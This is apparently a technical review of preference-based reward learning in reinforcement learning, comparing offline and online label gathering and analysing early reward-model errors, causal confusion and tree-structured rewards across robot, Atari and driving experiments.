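N is the number of labels, and k reflects the range of possible rewards and the confidence required. E is the loss from errors in the environment model, which shrinks with more recordings and grows when they cover the best policy poorly. C measures how poorly the recordings cover the best policy for learning the reward, and it can be very large because each label applies to a whole trajectory. Simulation removes C, but E remains in both approaches, and more labels do not reduce it.

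For simulated trajectories, the number of labels needed to get within D points of the best policy grows as 1/(D − E)², where E is the loss due to errors in the environment model. If D is 20, increasing E from 10 to 15 halves D − E and quadruples the number of labels the guarantee requires. This bound is a worst case, and errors in the environment and reward models sometimes cancel. It also assumes that the algorithm finds the exact optimum at every step, which the practical version only approximates.

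In the experiments, a synthetic oracle answered the queries. The researchers counted the labels needed to come within 20 points of the best policy on a 100-point scale, averaged over six runs.

| Task | Stored trajectories, chosen by disagreement | Simulated trajectories | Real trajectories, gathered online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-state example | 30 | 4 | 4 |
| Small grid | 66 | 49 | 32 |
| Four connected rooms | 53 | 41 | 25 |
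| HalfCheetah, random recordings | 71 | 50 | 36 |
| Simulated sepsis treatment | 642 | 225 | 75 |

Simulated queries needed fewer labels than stored ones on every task. Online queries never needed more labels than simulated ones, and needed only a third as many for sepsis, the task most like the settings that motivate offline gathering. These results therefore don't support a claim that recordings save labels compared with fresh behaviour. The online method has an advantage beyond its labels, because each real trajectory also improves its model of the environment. Pace and colleagues include it as an upper bound on what an offline method could achieve. They argue for offline gathering because a hospital can't use the online method at all.

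### Good policies from ten labels

*OPRIDE*, published in April 2026, returns to stored trajectories but selects them differently. Suppose two stored trajectories show different ways of driving a car into a ditch, and the reward models disagree sharply about which is worse. Selecting by disagreement would mean asking someone to compare them, although the answer can't affect which route is best.

The algorithm therefore works with value functions, which estimate the total reward still to come from a given state. It trains several reward models, derives a value function V from each, and looks for the two trajectories, A and B, that maximize

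|(V₁(A) − V₂(A)) − (V₁(B) − V₂(B))|.

If the first function assigns 5 to A and 2 to B, and the second assigns 3 to A and 6 to B, the result is 6, because each function scores a different trajectory much higher. If both score A three points above B, the result is zero and the question would provide no information. The paper describes this search as exploration within the dataset.

A second component guards against rewards that the model has overestimated. Offline algorithms compute the value of an action as its immediate reward plus a discount factor times the value of the next state. The factor is usually just below 1. At 0.99, a next state worth 10 adds 9.9. The algorithm finds the roughly 30% of steps in each training batch where the estimates from its several value functions vary most, and lowers the factor there to about 0.7. The same next state then adds only 7, so the agent has less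 reason to pursue a doubtful reward. With random queries, lowering the factor this way beat an earlier safeguard on six of seven tasks.

Most of the tests used Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, with ten labels per task. Each dataset held 1,000 trajectories, of which 50 came from a competent but noisy program and 950 from a version that acted at random 80% of the time. The algorithm averaged 67 on a normalized scale over ten tasks (the paper reports 65, which doesn't match its individual scores), compared with 30 for OPRL and 57 for an earlier method that also seeks information about the best policy. The three averages on mazes for a four-legged robot were 57, 27 and 53.

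The paper includes the zero-reward control needed in light of the benchmark finding. On a sweeping task, the zero reward scored 29 and the algorithm scored 79, so the ten labels were clearly useful. On a pushing task, the zero reward scored 58 and the algorithm scored 59. OPRL, with ten labels, scored 11 on the pushing task, which suggests that a reward fitted badly to a few labels can be worse than no reward. Some of the algorithm's lead over OPRL may come from avoiding this harm. However, the zero-reward score of 58 is uncertain, because another table gives 1.2 for behavioural cloning on the pushing task, and training on a zero reward should produce roughly the same policy.

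More labels improved the scores, but only up to a point. On a hammering task, the score rose from 50 with ten labels to 76 with twenty, then levelled off at about 80. On a disassembly task, it rose from 27 to only 38 with a hundred labels, so something other than the number of labels was limiting the agent. The algorithm also worked with human labels. Fifteen people made 50 comparisons each on five Atari games, and the algorithm beat the other offline methods on every game, scoring 257 points on Breakout against 154 for the next best.

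### When the recordings lack the behaviour that matters

The main objection to offline gathering is that a fixed set may not contain the behaviour the agent needs to learn about. Christiano and colleagues' Atari agents did badly when nearly all the labels were for early, unskilled play. But those agents kept training without constraint against a fixed reward, so they could move far from anything a person had judged. An offline algorithm keeps the agent's behaviour close to the recorded trajectories, so that result is weaker evidence against offline gathering than it first appears.

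Defenders of offline gathering also recommend varied recordings. Random control was enough for the cart and pole because the pole swings through every angle by itself. Pace and colleagues found that better recordings reduce the number of labels needed. With stored trajectories chosen by disagreement, HalfCheetah needed 71 labels on random recordings, 49 on medium ones and 45 on a mixture of medium and expert ones. Some of that saving may have come from the recordings themselves, since a trivial reward can already do well on skilled data. Skilled recordings also need variety. When every recording in the five-state example followed the best policy, the trajectories were all alike and comparing them gave the reward model little information.

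Cautious training can produce a weak agent even when its normalized score is high. In the tests by Shin and colleagues, HalfCheetah scored 114 on random recordings, but on that dataset a score of 100 corresponds to a return of only 11, and 114 to about 52. The same algorithm with the true reward earned 4,096 on medium recordings. The reward model had matched the true reward, but the agent could barely run because AWR stayed too close to recordings of random movement. Conservative Q-learning earned 3,141 from the same random recordings with the true reward, so a different algorithm can recover much of the lost performance.

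Simulated trajectories can go beyond the recordings, but only as far as the environment model remains accurate. When Pace and colleagues removed the penalty for uncertain transitions in their five-state example, performance fell, and with few recordings the number of labels needed rose sharply. Similarly, the main guarantee in *OPRIDE* lets the algorithm generate new trajectories from the policies it compares. If it can use only stored ones, the bound gains a term that depends on how much more often the best policy visits a state than the recordings do. That term falls with more recordings but not with more labels. For a car whose recordings never reach the goal, the term is infinite, so the guarantee provides no useful bound.

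A fixed set also offers no way to find out that the result is wrong, for example because the reward model has learned to reward a feature that merely accompanied good behaviour in every recording. In all these experiments, the researchers measured success by running the finished policy in a simulator, which a hospital doesn't have. Pace and colleagues add that theory can't determine the right strength for their penalties, so the user has to set it. Someone must eventually let the policy act on real patients or roads, where it may meet situations that no labeller has judged.

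## Why online reward learning starts slowly and partly wrong

Online gathering can supply behaviour that no recording contains, but only once the agent can produce it. In the first rounds, an untrained car lurches about near its starting point, and people have to compare those attempts. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) observe in *PEBBLE* that online methods need many queries before they show progress. Meanwhile, the agent is already learning from a reward model that was trained on only a few labels and ranks some behaviours wrongly. We can call this early-stage misalignment.

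### Two bad attempts are hard to rank

Suppose the car drives in a small circle in one early clip, and jerks backwards and stops in another. The clips look very different, but both attempts are about equally far from reaching the goal. *DAPPER* (Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues, 2025), a method for teaching four-legged robots to walk, distinguishes between how different two clips look and how much they differ in merit. A query is hard when the two clips have similar merit, even if the movements look very different.

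The Bradley-Terry model lets us calculate how much such a query can teach. Suppose the true rewards of two clips differ by d, and we have no idea which clip is better. The labeller picks the better one with probability p = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)). One label then provides 1 − H(p) bits of information about which is better, where

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

is the binary entropy, the uncertainty that remains after the label. A perfectly reliable answer would provide one bit.

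| Difference in true reward | Chance of picking the better clip | Bits per label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 0.007 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.16 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.47 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.72 |

A label on the last pair gives about as much information as a hundred labels on the first. To identify the better clip of the first pair with 95% reliability, we would need a majority vote of about 280 independent labellers. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* assumes that a person answers 750 queries an hour. At that rate, an hour of labelling provides about 540 bits if the difference is 3, and about 5 bits if it is 0.2.

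*S-EPOA* (2024) reports an experiment in which people compared clips whose true scores the researchers knew. For a simulated running robot, for example, they were told to prefer the clip in which it ran faster. People's answers matched the true ranking less often as the difference in score shrank.

Most simulated experiments leave this problem out, because their oracle always picks the clip with the higher true reward, however small the difference. *PB²* (Driss, Davey and Akrour, 2025) used an oracle that answered at random whenever two clips' returns (total true rewards) were within 10% of each other. On a walking task, a single-agent method called QPA then reached a return of about 400, while the paper's own method, which trains several agents to behave differently, reached about 750. With a perfect oracle, the two methods performed about equally well. Learning therefore probably starts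 more slowly with human labellers than results from perfect oracles suggest.

Even a perfect oracle can't rank two clips that both score zero. In the Atari games Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the score rarely changes, so a large share of the comparisons in the 2018 Atari experiments were ties. The oracle's labels also didn't show how much better one clip was than another, since a 10-point clip gets the same label against an 11-point clip as against a 100-point one.

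### The agent seeks out what the reward model overrates

The first labels cover a narrow range of behaviour, and the reward model has to extrapolate to everything else. In a navigation example from Driss and colleagues, the reward model favoured the upper left of the map after four labels, so the agent headed there. This guess was consistent with the labels, but the highest true reward was elsewhere.

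McKinney and colleagues examined such errors in a small world of two rooms joined by a narrow doorway, where the agent earned reward for staying in the inner room. The agent that gathered the labels spent most of its time there, so few labels covered the outer room. A single reward network sometimes gave places in the outer room more reward than anywhere in the inner room. When the researchers froze the reward and trained new agents on it, some did much better than the original agent, but almost as many earned almost no reward. When the reward was the average of five networks, every new agent did at least as well as the original, because averaging lowers a mistakenly high reward that only one network predicts.

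The original agent, however, did about equally well with one network or five, because it rarely went where the errors were. The experiment shows that false peaks exist and attract agents that start from scratch, but not that they harm an agent during its own first rounds. The Atari experiments provide more direct evidence. An agent's score sometimes dropped for a while as its predicted reward rose, especially when the labels were noisy. In the runs with human labels, new labels arrived about every six hours. The agent took about 1.2 million steps in between, ample time to learn from a mistaken reward.

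Small errors can also add up. *RIME* (2024) gives a bound for an agent whose reward model is wrong by at most δ per step, on average over the behaviour that the agent produces. The error in the agent's estimate of long-run reward is then at most

δ / (1 − γ),

where γ is the discount factor. With γ at 0.99, an average error of 0.1 per step can become an error of 10. This is a worst case, since errors in opposite directions partly cancel. But an agent that seeks out overrated behaviour will tend to meet errors in the same direction, so we can't count on much cancellation.

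### Stored experience goes out of date

Many learning algorithms keep a replay buffer, a store of past steps that the agent learns from repeatedly. Each entry usually contains the state, the action, the next state and the reward. Suppose the reward model initially gives the car 5 points for crossing the goal at full speed, and new labels lower this to −2. The buffer still contains every earlier crossing with its old reward of 5, so the agent keeps learning to speed through the goal.

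The agent's value estimates also go out of date when the reward model changes. At a discount factor of 0.99, an estimate sums rewards over roughly the next hundred steps. If an update to the reward model lowers the reward for every step by 1, the correct estimate falls by 100, and the agent needs more training to lower its own estimate.

*Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) analyses a related setting, in which the agent learns its reward from demonstrations while it trains. When the reward keeps changing, the variance of the value estimates grows in proportion to the variance of the changing part, and overestimation gets worse. The same reasoning should apply to any reward that changes during training, including one learned from comparisons, although the analysis doesn't cover that case.

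How much the reward changes depends partly on the number of labels. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) measures, on two walking tasks, how much the predicted reward of each stored step varied between updates. With few labels, reward models that also encoded how the environment responds to actions gave steadier predictions than ordinary ones, but with more labels the difference was small. Agents trained with the steadier models also performed better, though steadiness may be only part of the reason.

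### An agent that has settled produces few useful comparisons

Online gathering draws its next queries from the agent's current behaviour. Each new policy is a small adjustment of the last, so it tends to behave similarly. Kadokawa and colleagues call this policy bias. If the car has learned to drive to the upper left, nearly every query will compare two drives to the upper left. The answers may refine that route without revealing that the goal is elsewhere.

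Driss and colleagues continued their navigation example until the agents had received 20 labels. The single agent trained by QPA, which gathers labels only on the agent's current behaviour, was still stuck in the region it had favoured after four labels. A group of three agents trained to behave differently from one another had found a way to the high-reward region.

An ensemble of reward networks did not prevent this in a test by Driss and colleagues. They gave each agent in a group its own network, which could have led the agents to different places, but the networks turned out very similar and the group performed much like a single agent.

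Annotators can make the problem worse by trying to help. In the Atari experiments, they preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, which created what the researchers call "reward pits", where the agent repeated the same fruitless behaviour. The reward model can also get stuck. Bewley and colleagues found this when they extended an existing decision tree of rewards after each batch of labels, so they rebuilt the tree from scratch each time.

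### Demonstrations before the first query

In the Atari experiments of 2018, researchers addressed the slow start by using recorded play to show the agent roughly what to do. They had three to nine episodes from an expert game tester for each of nine games, and the agent first learned to imitate these recordings. An annotator, usually a synthetic oracle, then compared 500 pairs of clips from the agent's play, and the reward model learned from those comparisons. The agent practiced more on the recordings before starting its online rounds, which used another 6,300 labels over 50 million steps.

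The first queries therefore showed fairly competent play. This addresses the difficulty of ranking two bad attempts and gives the reward model labels close to good behaviour, so it has less to extrapolate. The program kept stored experience up to date by leaving rewards out of the replay buffer and calculating them each time the agent learned from a stored step.

Demonstrations helped most in games that are hard to explore. With preferences alone, agents made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, and in Hero extra labels didn't help. In Qbert, an agent with demonstrations and about 1,100 labels beat one with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations. The researchers estimate that demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given score. A fifth of the demonstrations, often a single episode, was enough to improve performance significantly.

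A poor demonstration can also mislead the agent. In the racing game Enduro, the expert drove worse than the trained agents, and demonstrations lowered the agents' scores. In some runs, the program paired every clip from the first 500 queries with a clip of the expert and automatically marked the expert's as better. These 1,000 extra labels helped in Private Eye, Hero and Montezuma's Revenge but did harm in Breakout, where the expert never used the strong tactic of sending the ball behind the wall.

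Private Eye is also an example of a learned reward doing damage. Imitation alone produced a good player, but training it on ordinary preference labels made it much worse. Adding the automatic labels prevented this. Each setting had only three runs, so small differences between games mean little, but the complete failures in two games when demonstrations were left out are hard to attribute to chance.

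### Exploration before the first query

Demonstrations require somebody who can perform the task, and Lee and colleagues wanted a method that did without them. Their agent explores for 10,000 steps before anyone labels anything. During this phase, it earns a reward for novelty,

log(distance from the current state to its k-th nearest neighbour),

where the neighbours are the states it has visited so far. A car that has spent all its time near the start earns more by driving somewhere new. The first queries can then compare a wider range of behaviour.

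Labelling then happens in sessions 20,000 steps apart. On Quadruped, a four-legged robot, each session had 70 queries, so 1,400 labels lasted about 400,000 steps. After every session, the program refits the reward model and recalculates the reward of every step in the replay buffer, so the agent can reuse old experience, including the initial exploration. Christiano and colleagues chose algorithms to cope with a changing reward, but these learn only from fresh behaviour and so need many more steps.

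With 1,400 labels from a perfect oracle, the agents matched agents trained on the true reward in three walking and running tasks. An updated version of the 2017 method did not match the same method trained on the true reward, even with up to 2,100 labels. The two methods differ in several ways, so Lee and colleagues tested the changes one at a time on Quadruped. Recalculating old rewards produced a large gain, and adding exploration made learning faster and the final agent better. Exploration also improved the updated 2017 method on two of the three tasks.

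Because the oracle never made mistakes, exploration can't have helped by making its queries easier to answer. The gain must have come from the wider range of behaviour in the queries or from the agent's extra experience. With human labellers, easier queries might add a benefit that these tests don't measure. The researchers taught a one-legged robot to do a backflip with 50 queries, while the method's 2017 predecessor needed 900. This comparison is suggestive at best, since the trainers knew the method well and the two papers don't score the backflips on a common scale.

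Even with these changes, difficult tasks still need many labels. The label budgets for six robot-arm tasks ranged from 2,500 to 50,000. Recalculating stored rewards leaves the old value estimates in place until the agent learns new ones. Bewley and colleagues' planning agent has less to relearn, because its model of the aircraft's motion remains valid when the reward changes. They argue that this also lowers the risk of settling too early.

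### Keeping behaviour varied

Initial exploration doesn't prevent the agent from settling into one behavior later. Driss and colleagues begin with the exploration phase from 2021, then train three agents on a shared reward model. One maximizes the learned reward. The other two earn a bonus for visiting states that reveal which agent is acting, as long as their predicted return is at least 90% of the first agent's. Queries can therefore compare different agents that all do reasonably well by the current reward. After each reward update, the program switches the bonus off for a while so the agents can adapt.

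The results with very few labels are mixed. The table shows average true returns over five runs with a perfect oracle, and the last two columns show the same test for single-agent methods. Higher returns are better.

| Task and number of labels | Three varied agents | One agent, trained by QPA | One agent, trained by the method of Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, 4 labels | −211 | −406 | −324 |
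| Navigation, 10 labels | −127 | −112 | −165 |
| Maze, 8 labels | 19 | 31 | 33 |
| Maze, 20 labels | 146 | 111 | 98 |

With four labels, the group did best in navigation, but QPA had overtaken it by ten labels. In the maze, the group started behind and finished ahead. Individual runs varied widely, so these results are only weak evidence that variety helps. The much larger gap on the walking task with an unreliable oracle is better evidence, and it suggests that varied agents help largely by producing queries that are easier to answer.

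Kadokawa and colleagues train a new policy from scratch after every reward update. Each query compares the new policy with an earlier one. A second network learns from the queries that people found impossible to rank, and estimates whether a future pair will be easier. The new policy's reward is 60% this estimate and 40% the learned preferences. They report that their robots needed fewer queries than with earlier methods, especially when the behaviours were hard to rank. But each policy trains for about 4.9 million simulated steps before people answer the next ten queries, so the method needs fewer labels but far more computation.

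### Labels from other tasks

The more recent *PrefO2O* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) transfers preferences from tasks that people have already labelled. It trains a reward model on labels from several robot tasks, and a network that represents each labelled pair as a point in a common space. On a new task, the agent starts with this reward model. The program places the agent's new pairs in the same space and copies labels from labelled pairs that play a similar role. It gives copied labels less weight when a new pair looks unfamiliar. *PrefO2O* reports that its agents match or exceed agents trained with human labels on the new task, even though nobody labels that task for them.

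This removes the uninformative first queries, but the agent depends on preferences being similar across tasks. Wang and colleagues argue that people generally favour efficient movement and stable handling of objects. If the new task requires something different, the agent may quickly learn the wrong behaviour, and no new human label will correct it.

The saving also looks smaller when we count the labels on earlier tasks. Wang and colleagues say their method needs only a modest number of these, whereas an earlier transfer method needed thousands on each of about ten tasks, then hundreds or thousands on the new one. *UBP2* (2026) starts without a pretrained reward model, stored behaviour or a pretrained model of the environment, and argues that this is a more realistic test of how many labels a method needs.

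Some methods can use earlier labels but don't depend on them. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) describes a method that adjusts the reward model in only a limited number of directions, which it can find from an initial labelled dataset. When the researchers removed this dataset and picked the directions at random, the method still outperformed the other methods tested. Those methods also had no initial data, so the comparison doesn't show how many labels initial data would have saved.

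### Telling slow learning from wrong learning

An agent may score poorly because its reward model gives it little guidance or guides it to the wrong behaviour. Labels on equally bad clips mostly slow learning, while extrapolation mostly leads the agent to learn the wrong thing. Outdated rewards can cause either problem, and an agent that has settled early tends to keep whichever one it has.

In simulation, we can plot the agent's true return and the return predicted by the reward model during training. If both stay flat, the agent is learning slowly. If the predicted return rises while the true return stagnates or falls, the agent is learning the wrong thing. In the Atari experiments, this second pattern appeared in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye when new agents were trained on frozen reward models.

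Two flat curves can also mean that the reward is sound but the agent isn't learning from it. Training the same agent on the true reward checks for this. The reward model also changes during training. The Atari program rescaled its rewards every 100,000 steps, so a rise in learned return between versions could partly reflect a change of scale. Scoring one fixed set of trajectories with every version would reveal such changes.

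Plotting learned reward against true reward for many clips shows how accurate the reward model is. If the model is right, the points lie on a rising straight line. If they form a shapeless cloud, the model provides little guidance, and a group of bad clips with high learned rewards shows where it is wrong. In Qbert, a reward model trained on human labels missed small differences over 25 steps, such as whether the agent had covered one tile or two, but matched the true score well over 1,000 steps. In Montezuma's Revenge, annotators penalized deaths that the game doesn't penalize, and the agent became passive.

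Freezing the reward and training a new agent on it tests whether the reward works without further labels. McKinney and colleagues found that giving a simulated running robot more practice between rounds of labelling improved the original agent, but new agents trained on the frozen reward did worse. They suspect that the labels had become concentrated on skilled running, which left the reward model unreliable for agents that had not yet learned to run. A new agent's failure can therefore reveal an error in the reward that the original agent no longer encounters.

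With human labellers there is usually no true return to plot, but a developer can test the reward model on fresh comparisons of the agent's current behaviour. A model that gives each option in every pair a 50% chance has a cross-entropy loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. A loss close to that suggests the model predicts preferences little better than chance, and a much higher loss means it is making confident mistakes.

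Which comparisons the reward model gets wrong also matters. In Enduro, the model's training loss was more than four times the lowest possible value, yet the agent played well. The score rises continuously with the car's speed, so the oracle had stated definite preferences between clips whose scores differed by a single point. The reward model couldn't reproduce those preferences, but it had learned that crashes were bad.

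## Whether later labels correct the early errors

A partly wrong reward does no lasting damage if later labels correct it. With online gathering, a labeller can mark down the behaviour that a mistaken reward produces, and the next version of the reward model should stop rewarding it. This is hard to check when the reward model is a neural network, because nobody can read off what the network rewards. Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, learned rewards that a person can read. They tested these on fixed recordings and on an agent's fresh behaviour, with both an oracle and people as labellers.

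### A reward in the form of a tree

Their reward function is a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no tests on the current state and action. Each path through the tests ends in a leaf, and all steps that end in the same leaf earn the same reward. In one tree for a simulated car, a distance to the goal below 1.16 units earned the highest reward, and a distance between 1.16 and 5.84 earned a smaller one. The program fits the tree in three stages.

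1. It estimates a score for each whole trajectory from the labels, using a close relative of the Bradley-Terry model.
2. It divides each trajectory's score evenly over its steps. The reward of a leaf is the average of these shares over all the labelled steps that fall in it.
3. It adds tests where they best separate high shares from low ones, up to 100 leaves. It then removes tests one at a time, and keeps the tree with the best balance between accuracy and size.

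Suppose a good trajectory of 200 steps scores 20, or 0.1 a step, and a bad one of the same length scores −10, or −0.05 a step. A leaf that contains 30 steps of the good trajectory and 10 of the bad one gets a reward of (30 × 0.1 − 10 × 0.05) / 40, or about 0.06. The leaf gets this reward because the good trajectory passed through it, whether or not those steps helped. A neural network can make the same mistake of rewarding steps that didn't help, but we can see the mistake in a tree.

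### Four ways of gathering the labels

Bewley and Lecue used four tasks. In Pendulum the agent swings a pole upright and holds it there, and in LunarLander it lands a craft gently on a pad. In FoodLava it moves through a small maze, away from lava and towards food. In RoboCar it drives past four obstacles to a goal whose position changes from run to run. Learning each reward took 600 to 620 labels, about an hour of a person's time.

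For the offline conditions, they trained a "pilot" agent on the true reward and kept the trajectories from its whole training, from clumsy to skilled. This is a fairer test of offline gathering than Christiano and colleagues' main ablation, where the fixed set came from an agent that had learned almost nothing. But it also favors offline gathering, because a developer who needs to learn a reward can't train a pilot on the true one. They call their pilots "somewhat contrived".

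| Trajectories | Labeller | Result by the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | Oracle | Level with the pilot on Pendulum and RoboCar, slightly below on LunarLander and FoodLava |
| Offline | 62 people, ten labels each per task | Slightly below the oracle result on Pendulum and LunarLander; failed on FoodLava and RoboCar |
| Online | Oracle | Slightly better than offline on Pendulum and FoodLava, slightly worse on LunarLander and RoboCar |
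| Online | One person, on FoodLava and LunarLander only | Declined after an early freeze of the reward; nearly level with the pilot after a later one |

When the oracle supplied the labels, online and offline gathering reached similar final results. New behaviour seems to add little when the recordings include skilled behaviour and the labels are consistent. The online agents had to discover skilled behaviour themselves, starting from a reward fitted to a handful of labels, so their early errors can't have been permanent.

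The correction is visible in the tree from one online FoodLava run, which the authors picked at random. After the fourth batch of labels, the program merged four leaves into one. Between the eighth and tenth batches, it split a leaf, merged it and split it again at a different threshold. The final tree placed its highest reward where the two coordinates exceeded 7.95 and 8.06, close to the food's actual boundary of 8 on both.

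### What the survey labels taught the car

The two offline failures with human labels are examples of causal confusion, in which a reward model rewards something that merely accompanied good behaviour. In FoodLava, the reward model assigned a large reward to the whole upper third of the maze. Most recorded trajectories that reached this area went on to the food, so the labels did little to distinguish reaching the area from reaching the food. The trained agent solved most of the maze and then had no incentive to finish.

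In RoboCar, the car always starts facing right, so the pilot reached goals on the right most easily. Most of its successful drives went straight ahead, so the tree penalized leaving a narrow horizontal band. When the car was far from the goal, the tree also rewarded it for pointing more than about 124 degrees away from the goal. Successful drives had often begun by turning away to get around an obstacle, while many failed ones had headed straight for the goal and stayed stuck against an obstacle for the rest of the run. Late in training, one agent drove straight ahead although the goal was behind it, and the learned reward ranked this run in the top tenth.

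Bewley and Lecue attribute the confusion to biases in the recordings. However, the oracle labelled pairs from the same recordings, and the resulting RoboCar agent did as well as the pilot. The recordings made the confusion possible, but something about the labels must have contributed. People may have judged collisions inconsistently, as Bewley and Lecue suggest, and the participants' ranking of how hard the tasks were to judge predicted which ones would fail. The program also chose the oracle's queries adaptively, updating the reward every 60 labels, but chose the survey's pairs at random because the answers arrived over a week from people working separately.

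According to the paper, online gathering should make such a confusion less likely to persist, because people could penalize the first signs of it. This is plausible, but the paper never tests RoboCar online with a human labeller. Each offline condition also produced only one reward function per task. The five repeats trained five agents on that function, so they don't show how often a new set of labels would lead to the same mistake.

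### Freezing the reward too early

In the online study with human labels, one author did the labelling. At first the program froze the reward after 100 episodes (single runs of the task), and the agent then trained for another 300 episodes on FoodLava and 100 on LunarLander. On both tasks the agent soon earned a high learned reward, but its true performance gradually declined after the freeze.

The trees show the errors in both rewards. In FoodLava, the area of highest reward was in the right place but extended beyond the food, so the agent learned to stop just short. In LunarLander, the reward depended on being close to the ground but not on vertical speed, so the agent came down fast and crashed. Both rewards were good enough to guide an unskilled agent, and their errors appeared only when the agent became skilled enough to exploit them. By then, no labels were left to correct them.

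One further run of each task spread the same number of labels over a longer period, 300 episodes for FoodLava and 190 for LunarLander. In FoodLava, the area of highest reward now lay entirely inside the food region. In LunarLander, the new tree rewarded slow descent and penalized speeds above 0.55, so the agent learned to slow down as it approached the ground. True performance nearly reached the pilot's and showed no sign of decline.

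This is the most direct evidence that later labels can correct a reward, but it consists of two runs on each of two tasks. The labeller was an author who had seen the first attempt fail and may have watched for the same errors in the second. Spreading out the labels also shortened the period of training on a frozen reward, from 300 episodes to 100 in FoodLava and from 100 to 10 in LunarLander. A gradual decline would be hard to detect in ten episodes, so the LunarLander result may be partly due to stopping early.

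We also can't compare this study directly with the offline survey, because the survey's labels came from 62 people on random pairs, while the online labels came from one expert on pairs that the program selected. Only FoodLava failed offline with human labels and succeeded online with them, and any of these differences could explain the change.

### Why early behaviour collects too many labels

Labelling at a steady rate throughout training might look like an even way to spread the labels, but it favours early behaviour. Bewley and Lecue show why. Suppose that k labels arrive at a constant rate while the agent produces N trajectories, so that each new trajectory brings k/N labels. When n trajectories exist, there are n(n − 1) ordered pairs, and we assume each is equally likely to be chosen. A pair becomes available when its later member arrives. If that member is trajectory number m, the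 expected number of labels for the ordered pair is

(k/N) × [1/(m(m − 1)) + 1/((m + 1)m) + … + 1/(N(N − 1))].

Each term 1/(n(n − 1)) equals 1/(n − 1) − 1/n, so everything cancels except the first and last parts:

(k/N) × [1/(m − 1) − 1/N], which is proportional to N/(m − 1) − 1.

With 100 trajectories, this last quantity is 99 for the pair of the first two trajectories. It falls to 9 when the later member is the 11th trajectory, 1 when it is the 51st, and 0.01 when it is the 100th. Early pairs are available for longer, and at first there are few others to choose from. The real imbalance is smaller because the program never repeats a pair, a rule the derivation leaves out. Even so, most comparisons would concern earlier versions of the agent.

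The correction is to collect labels in growing batches and to require that each pair include at least one trajectory produced since the last batch. If a batch follows every f trajectories, batch number b should contain

k × [f²(2b − 1) − f] / [N(N − 1)]

labels, rounded to a whole number. The bracket in the numerator counts the ordered pairs that have just become available, so every pair ends up with the same chance of a label. For 600 labels, 100 episodes and a batch every ten episodes, the schedule is as follows.

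| Batch | After episode | Labels in the batch | Labels so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 20 | 18 | 23 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 53 |
| 5 | 50 | 54 | 149 |
| 8 | 80 | 90 | 383 |
| 10 | 100 | 115 | 600 |

The drawback is a very weak reward at the start. From episode 11 to episode 20, the agent trains on a reward learned from five labels. Because the program requires every new pair to include a trajectory that already has a label, five labels can cover at most six of the first ten trajectories. A constant rate would have supplied about 60 labels by then. Christiano and colleagues made the opposite choice on their robot tasks, where a quarter of the labels compared behavior from an untrained policy. The corrected schedule doesn't collect a quarter of its labels until halfway to the freeze.

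The longer FoodLava run had even fewer labels early on. With 600 labels and 300 episodes, the formula gives one label in the first batch and 67 in the first 100 episodes, by which time the shorter run had used all 600. The longer run still ended with the better reward. If that result is more than luck, a poor early reward is acceptable as long as enough labels remain for the behaviour it leads to.

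### Rebuilding the reward from all the labels

More labels help only if the reward model can change in response to them. In the original method, each update extended the existing tree and then removed tests, starting with the most recent. A test added near the root when there were only a few labels was therefore among the last to be removed, and every later test had to fit below it.

This helps explain the lock-in that led Bewley and colleagues to regrow the tree from scratch at each update in their follow-up on aircraft handling. The rules still tended to settle, because each update adds only a few labels to a growing set.

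With 1,000 oracle labels over 200 trajectories, agents trained on these trees came fairly close to agents with the true reward. On a scale where 0 is the result with the true reward and 1 is the result of a random policy, the better kind of tree had a median shortfall of 0.12, 0.04 and 0.05 on the three tasks. Neural networks had smaller shortfalls, at 0.00, −0.03 and 0.01. These figures don't measure how much lock-in hurts performance, because all the trees compared were regrown.

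The follow-up also dropped the corrected schedule. It compared each new trajectory with about five randomly chosen earlier ones, so a given earlier trajectory had about a one-in-two chance of being compared with the 11th but only a one-in-twenty chance of being compared with the 101st. This brought back the early bias, but the agents still learned well. An uneven spread of labels may not matter much when an oracle provides them and the reward model is retrained from scratch each time.

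Some causal confusion remained but did no visible harm. The best tree for a task in which one jet chases another used several features absent from the true reward, such as closing speed. It also had not learned the ideal distance of 20 units, since its lowest distance threshold was 43.3. The agent trained on it still did slightly better than one trained on the true reward, possibly because the extra features provided useful guidance during training.

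### Accurate on the test, wrong in use

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied causal confusion that did serious harm. For each of several simulated robot tasks, they recorded an expert policy with anywhere from none to all of its actions replaced by random ones, so the recordings covered every level of skill. An oracle then compared all 52,326 pairs of 324 such recordings. Reward models trained on these comparisons predicted unseen ones very well, but agents trained with those reward models did badly.

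| Task | Unseen comparisons predicted correctly | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target with a jointed arm | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a patient with a spoon | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch on a patient's arm | 93% | 1% | 97% |

Agents trained on the learned rewards scored higher under those rewards than the experts did, so a weak learning algorithm can't explain these failures. On the feeding task, the agent scored 277 and the expert 124 under the learned reward, but the agent scored −27 and the expert 129 under the true reward.

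The feeding robot shows how a model can pass the test and still be wrong. If y is the spoon's distance in front of the patient's mouth, negative when the spoon is behind it, a correct reward would include −|y|, which is highest at the mouth. The learned reward behaved more like −y. The two terms are equal when the spoon is in front of the mouth, as it was in nearly all the recordings. Ten centimetres behind the mouth, the correct term is −10 and the learned one is +10, so the robot moved the spoon towards the patient's head and past it.

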